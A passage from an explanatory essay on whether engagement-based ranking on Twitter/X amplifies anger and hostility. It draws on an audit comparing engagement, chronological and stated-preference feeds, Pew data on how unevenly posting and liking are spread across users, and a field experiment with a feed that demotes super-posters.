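Musk's account complicates the comparison further. His posts appeared 1,387 times in the engagement feeds and 151 times in the chronological feeds. The next most common account in the engagement feeds appeared 295 times. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had deployed code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied. The audit therefore covers an unusual two weeks on Twitter, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall.

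The audit does not show that the feed had a lasting effect on anyone's politics, because it measured how people felt immediately after each post. Milli and colleagues point to a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram that replaced the ranking algorithm for some users and found no significant effect on their hostility to the other political side.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not, then kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random.

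The feed based on users' answers contained less anger and sadness, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile posts than the engagement feed. Each person's answers shaped only their own feed, so other people's habits would not have affected what a user saw.

The feed became less hostile almost entirely because it showed people fewer posts by their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents stayed about as common. A feed like this may be pleasant to read, but it may also shelter people more from disagreement.

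That result may depend on the small pool of posts. The researchers had only about twenty per person to choose from, and the engagement formula had picked roughly half of them. Participants might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

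A platform can't ask every user about every post. It would have to survey some users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers, which could bring back self-selection.

### Who supplies the replies and likes

A minority of users writes nearly all the posts on Twitter. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* tracked 917 public accounts of American adults for three months in 2021. The most active quarter produced 97% of the posts. Its members posted a median of 65 times a month, while the median for the other three-quarters was zero.

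Most of these posts are also training labels. Among the most active quarter of users, 49% of posts were retweets, 33% were replies and 14% were original. Even if every post by the other users were a reply or a retweet, the active quarter would still supply about 96% of all replies and retweets. That split is much more lopsided than the one in WebGPT's paid annotation.

Likes take less effort, but they were unevenly distributed too. Adweek reports Pew's earlier finding that the median user in the most prolific tenth liked 70 posts a month, while the median user among the rest liked one. If everyone had matched their group's median, the top tenth would have supplied 89% of the likes. This is only a rough estimate, because a median can be far from an average.

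The active users differed from everyone else in more than intensity. Using a slightly different cut-off of 20 posts a month, Pew found that heavy and light posters had broadly similar demographics, apart from age. But 77% of heavy posters used Twitter to express opinions, compared with 29% of light posters. Heavy posters were also about twice as likely to have experienced harassment there, yet less likely to see the tone of discussion as a major problem. A model trained mainly on their reactions may therefore learn from people who tolerate incivility better than the average reader does.

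These figures all predate Musk's purchase of Twitter in late 2022 and cover only Americans. They also leave out passive signals, such as how long someone looks at a post, which even quiet users supply.

### Active users, intense posters or everyone

The extra anger in the engagement feed could have come from active users supplying most of the labels, from intense posters supplying most of the content, or from nearly everyone reacting more to provocation. All three explanations can be true at once, but they need different remedies.

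Active users can affect other people's feeds even though the predictions are personal, because the model has little data on users who rarely react. Suppose 10 active users see 100 hostile posts each and reply to 6% of them, while 90 light users see 10 each and reply to 1%. Together they reply to 69 of 1,900, or 3.6%. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it predicts a 3.6% chance of a reply for a light user as well. At Twitter's 2023 weight for replies, that adds 0.49 points to a hostile post's score, enough to rank it above the holiday photo, which scores 0.165. The correct prediction of 1% would add 0.135, and the photo would rank higher.

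Weighting each person equally would lower the prediction to 1.5%, but the hostile post would still rank narrowly ahead, with a score of 0.20. Better personalisation would completely fix the problem for these light users. X's current model uses each viewer's recent history and a learned profile, but it has the least data on light users.

The audit can't test this explanation because it has no record of whose actions trained the model. It provides better evidence about the supply of content. If the engagement feed were angry only because intense posters wrote most of what was available, the chronological feed would be just as angry. The engagement feed was angrier, so supply alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the formula drew partly on different authors. In the engagement feed, 43% of posts came from accounts the reader didn't follow, compared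 with 31% in the chronological feed.

The audit fits the idea that everyone reacts to provocation, but it doesn't test that idea directly either. Participants said whether they wanted each post, not whether they would have replied to it. Milli and colleagues take the gap between engagement and stated wishes as support for the theory that algorithms exploit people's automatic reactions. They may be right, but a user could also receive unwanted political posts because the model learned from other people who wanted them, or at least enjoyed arguing with them.

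Larger engagement counts have the same limitation. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own. If a quarter of users supply almost all the retweets, this result mostly describes those users rather than people in general.

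Telling these explanations apart would require X's own logs. The company could check whether users who rarely react are also more likely to reply to hostile posts when they see them. It could also retrain the model with equal total weight for each user, as Meta could with hearts, and see whether the feed became calmer.

### A feed that demotes the busiest posters

Northwestern University (2026) describes a field experiment that compared three feeds over two months, using roughly 20 million posts and weekly surveys of participants. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, in the style of X and Meta. Another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", demoted "super-posters" and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

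The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. This matches Facebook's experience after it stopped rewarding angry reactions, and it suggests that a feed can reduce the influence of the most extreme voices without driving people away.

The experiment is weaker evidence that super-posters were the cause. Its feed also demoted toxic posts directly, which reduces them no matter who wrote them, so the experiment can't show how much the limit on super-posters added. A feed that demoted only super-posters would show that, though it still wouldn't measure the influence of people who rarely post but reply often.
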